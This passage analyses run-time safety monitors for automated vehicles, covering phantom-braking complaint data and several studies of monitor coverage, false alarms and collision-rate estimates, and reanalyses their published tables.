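The rate of needless braking per kilometre cannot be calculated from these figures, because the regulator's summaries do not give the distance driven. Complaint numbers also depend on publicity. NHTSA found that complaints rose around a recall, media reports and the opening of its own investigation. Tesla released two software updates to address the problem in early 2022, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The software probably improved, but some drivers may have stopped reporting. NHTSA closed the case because it saw little demonstrated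 hazard, but stated that the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

Data on missed detections is even scarcer. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* summarises an investigation, begun in May 2026, into 16 crashes of cars running Avride's software. All the cars had a person in the driver's seat to supervise. Some of the cars failed to slow for stopped vehicles or hit objects that partly blocked the lane.

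Such a crash could result from a missed detection or from software that detected the object but misjudged the gap. Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August 2026 because of unsafe lane changes and merging rather than missed obstacles. To estimate U, an assessor would need to know what the detector reported before each crash and how many obstacles the cars met in total. No developer seems to have published such figures for 2025 or 2026.

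### A driving channel, a checking channel and a fallback

Developers often divide the work of an automated vehicle among three parts. A driving channel, usually with learned components, steers the car and sets its speed. A checking channel looks for signs of danger, preferably with different sensors and a program simple enough to verify. If it finds any, a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking, replaces the driving channel's plan.

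Suppose the driving channel would cause D collisions per kilometre on its own, and the checking channel and fallback together prevent a fraction C of them. If they also intervene needlessly F times per kilometre, and each needless intervention causes a collision with probability r_f, the collision rate is:

D · (1 − C) + F · r_f

C is lower than the fraction of dangers that the checking channel detects, because some alerts come too late for the car to stop.

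The fallback can have several levels. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, developed a monitor of this kind for a road-sign classifier:

1. Add haze and blur of different strengths to images of road signs, with one dataset for each combination.
2. Measure the classifier's accuracy on each dataset.
3. Label every image with the operating mode that its dataset's accuracy permits.
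4. Train a second neural network to predict this label from the image alone.

In the example, the vehicle drives normally when the accuracy is above 70%. Between 40% and 70% it limits its speed, which gives the software more time to collect images of each sign. Below 40% it hands control to a person or stops. The middle level reduces the hazard of the classifier giving no output, because the car can respond to a moderate drop in accuracy without braking hard.

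The thresholds are only illustrative. An accuracy threshold of 70% allows the car to drive normally while the classifier misreads up to three signs in ten. A developer could instead label the datasets by the classifier's rate of unsafe outputs on each. Handing over to a person also takes time, and a car at 100 km/h travels 278 metres if the driver needs ten seconds to take control.

### Counting image errors and counting accidents

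Guerin and colleagues tested a checking channel in the driving simulation mentioned earlier, in which a pedestrian steps out between parked cars. A neural network searches the camera images for pedestrians, and the car brakes if it finds one in a defined area ahead. The checking channel stops the car if the image has too little contrast or if detections in successive images are inconsistent, for example when an object suddenly appears in front of the car.

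They ran the scene 53 times, with 220 time steps per run and twelve kinds of image disturbance, including smoke, rain, sun flare and missing pixels. They then calculated the Safety Gain (SG), Residual Hazard (RH) and Availability Cost (AC) in two ways:

| What counts as a hazard | SG | RH | AC | Share of hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An image with a detection error | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 76% |
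| An accident | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 | 50% |

The Availability Cost differs most between counting images and counting accidents. When Guerin and colleagues counted images, they counted lost availability only on the 6.5% of images where the monitor raised an alert although the detector was right. When they counted accidents, they measured how long the car kept moving. Any alert stopped the car for the rest of the run, so a single alert at step 20 of 220 means the car is stopped for 91% of the run. Alerts on images with real detection errors also stop the car, even if the error would have done no harm. With these included, about 25% of images have an alert.

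The safety figures differ because most image errors do not cause an accident. The detector may miss the pedestrian in one image and find them in the next, or report an object that does not exist. Errors can cause an accident only if they occur when the car has to brake, and the monitor can be worse at detecting these errors than errors in general.

An accident rate of 15% in 53 runs corresponds to eight accidents, of which the monitor prevented four. The 95% confidence interval for the share it prevents is about 16% to 84%. This includes the 76% from the image count, so the experiment is too small to establish that the two shares differ. The difference in Availability Cost is much clearer, although 0.80 overstates the loss of availability because a real car could drive on after a false alarm.

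The simulation also included no hazard from a missing output, because the car stopped instantly and the safety score counted only collisions with the pedestrian. An Availability Cost of 0.80 is possible only if the monitor cut short at least 43 of the 53 runs. If one in ten of those stops had caused a rear-end collision, the monitor would have caused about as many accidents as it prevented.

### When further training weakens the monitor

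Terrosi and colleagues tested in simulation whether a developer can safely measure a monitor's coverage once and reuse the figure for each new version of the driving software. Their driving channel was a single neural network that learned by trial and error, and they saved five versions of it during training. The checking channel used LiDAR and a conventional program that tracked objects ahead and triggered emergency braking if the car came too close to them.

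They combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds into 2,400 scenarios. Each version of the network first drove every scenario without the monitor, until it crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the same drive with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Without this restriction, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never reached the dangerous situation, and the two drives would not have been comparable.

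The coverage is the share of crashes that the monitor prevented. The table gives crashes per kilometre for the lightest traffic and for traffic with twice as many vehicles:

| Version | Light: alone | Light: coverage | Light: with monitor | Dense: alone | Dense: coverage | Dense: with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
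| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

Version 5 drove best on its own, but the monitor was least effective with it. In dense traffic without the monitor, version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2. When both versions had the monitor, version 5 crashed 18% more often, because the monitor failed to prevent 40% of its crashes, compared with 25% for version 2.

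In the earlier signal example, retraining lowered the coverage but left the train as safe as before. Here the result was worse, because crashes that the monitor could not prevent rose from 0.17 to 0.20 per kilometre between versions 2 and 5 in dense traffic, while those it could prevent fell from 0.52 to 0.31. The training must therefore have added crashes of a kind the monitor handled badly.

Reusing the monitor's coverage from version 2 would have hidden this. Averaged over all four levels of traffic, version 5 with the monitor had 0.174 crashes per kilometre. Multiplying version 5's crash rate without the monitor by the share of crashes that the monitor missed with version 2 gives 0.107, which is 39% too low. With that estimate, version 5 would also have looked safer than version 2, which had 0.154 crashes per kilometre with the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers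 need to test the whole arrangement again after every change to the network. This takes far more work than testing the two channels separately.

The paper does not claim that such reversals are common. The simulated car was immature and still crashed every two to three kilometres at the end of training, and all five versions came from a single course of training. A mature car fails less often and possibly in different ways. But the result shows that coverage cannot be assumed to stay constant.

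The study also left out collisions caused by the monitor. With version 5 in dense traffic, the monitor raised a false alarm in 0.8% of the simulation's time steps, each a tenth of a second long. At 50 km/h, the car's top speed, this is almost six false alarms per kilometre, compared with 0.31 prevented crashes. If each alarm caused a separate emergency stop, and one stop in 19 led to a rear-end collision, the monitor would cause about as many crashes as it prevented.

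### Separating hazardous misses from harmless ones

Many detection errors, such as missing a parked car in a side street, do not affect safety. A monitor that reacted only to hazardous errors would avoid many needless interventions. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, tested whether a monitor based on fuzzy rules could single out the hazardous errors. A fuzzy rule links a loosely defined set of conditions to a prediction, for example that the detector is unreliable on a dark city street. People can read such rules and check whether they make sense.

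Salvi and colleagues used driving images labelled with the weather, road type and time of day, and measured brightness, contrast and blur. Their algorithm sorted the conditions of 6,127 training images into ten overlapping groups. The resulting rules predicted that the detector would miss objects in two of them, which represented clear nights and overcast days on city streets. The researchers excluded both groups from the conditions in which the car may drive itself, then tested the monitor on other images.

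They compared it with three common types of classifier and with random alarms, once for all missed objects and once only for missed cars in the area directly ahead, which they counted as hazardous:

| Monitor | SG, all misses | AC, all misses | SG, hazardous | RH, hazardous | AC, hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 |
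| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the fuzzy monitor can improve safety without reducing availability much, but the figures support only the claim about availability. The monitor's Safety Gain for hazardous misses is zero, meaning it caught none of them, and its Availability Cost is low because it rarely raised an alarm.

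The table is also inconsistent. As explained earlier, SG and RH should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals for hazardous misses range from 0.0038 to 0.0057. Converting the rates back into numbers of images suggests that they were not all divided by the same number. All the rows except the random one fit 13 hazardous misses, divided by 2,626 images for some monitors and by about 2,290 for others.

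If this is right, the neural network caught 11 of the 13 hazardous misses, but it withheld 77% of all outputs, and withholding that many at random would have caught 10. Naive Bayes caught 5, the same as expected at random, and the decision tree caught 3, fewer than the 5 expected at random. The fuzzy monitor withheld about 3% of outputs, and random withholding at that rate would also have caught none or one. So none of the monitors was clearly better than random withholding at finding hazardous misses. The test is also too small to rank them. Even if a monitor caught all 13, the lower 95% confidence limit on the share of hazardous misses it catches would be only 79%.

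Salvi and colleagues also calculated a collision rate for the detector in the permitted conditions. They assumed that the car travels at 40 km/h and meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres, that the detector misses each one with probability 0.23, and that every miss causes a crash. This gives 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ collisions per image, or about 18 an hour at ten images per second.

The assumption about crashes is very cautious, because the car's tracking software remembers objects that the detector has already found. According to the study, a crash requires 14 misses in a row. If misses were independent from image to image, this would happen about once in 10 million hours. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how strongly successive misses are correlated, which the study did not measure.

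### Traffic-sign failures in a vehicle risk model

A vehicle can also combine uncertainty about its classifier's output with other information when deciding how to react. Arshadizadeh and colleagues simulated this for a platoon, a group of automated vehicles that follow a leader at short distances. Each vehicle reads speed-limit signs with a neural network, and the SafeML check described earlier flags unusual images. A Bayesian network then combines the sign reading, any flag, the vehicle's speed, the gap to the next vehicle and sensor quality.

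The result is a probability for each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". Each state has its own response. The vehicle drives normally in the safest state, slows down at elevated risk, and may brake hard at high risk. If the classifier seems unreliable, the vehicle switches to a simpler form of cruise control.

In the published results, the gap and the sensor settings stay the same, so only two things affect the probabilities:

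| Monitor's flag | Speed compared with the limit read | Fully safe | Elevated or high risk | Critical ML failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flag, or no monitor | not above | 42% | 28% | 4% |
| No flag, or no monitor | above | 10% | 56% | 4% |
| Flagged | not above | 2% | 34% | 54% |
| Flagged | above | 3% | 40% | 42% |

The remaining probability is split between two intermediate states. Without the monitor, a vehicle that misreads a sign and is within the misread limit gets the same result as one that has read the sign correctly, with "fully safe" as the most probable state. With the monitor, a flagged reading makes "critical ML failure" the most probable state, even if the speed and distance seem normal.

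The model does not distinguish unsafe outputs from safe-side errors. In one example, the classifier read a limit of 30 as 80, which could make a vehicle drive far too fast. In another, it read 100 as 60, which would only slow the vehicle down. The probability of a critical failure was 54% in both cases. The software could distinguish the two cases by estimating how probable each lower limit is, as in the earlier example of the sign read as 80.

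The 54% results from the probabilities built into the Bayesian network, and Arshadizadeh and colleagues did not compare it with how often flagged readings were wrong, so it is also not an estimate of u(x). They report results with the monitor for only ten selected examples. The monitor flagged all six signs that the table lists as misread, though they mention that it sometimes fails to flag an error. It also flagged two signs that the classifier had read correctly. Ten examples are too few to estimate the monitor's coverage or false-alarm rate.

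They consider the false alarms non-disruptive because the vehicle only changes to a more cautious mode. In a platoon, however, the next vehicle is close behind, so a sudden change of speed could be dangerous. To include this risk, the model would need the probability that each response causes a collision, which could be much higher for hard braking than for a gradual increase in the gap.
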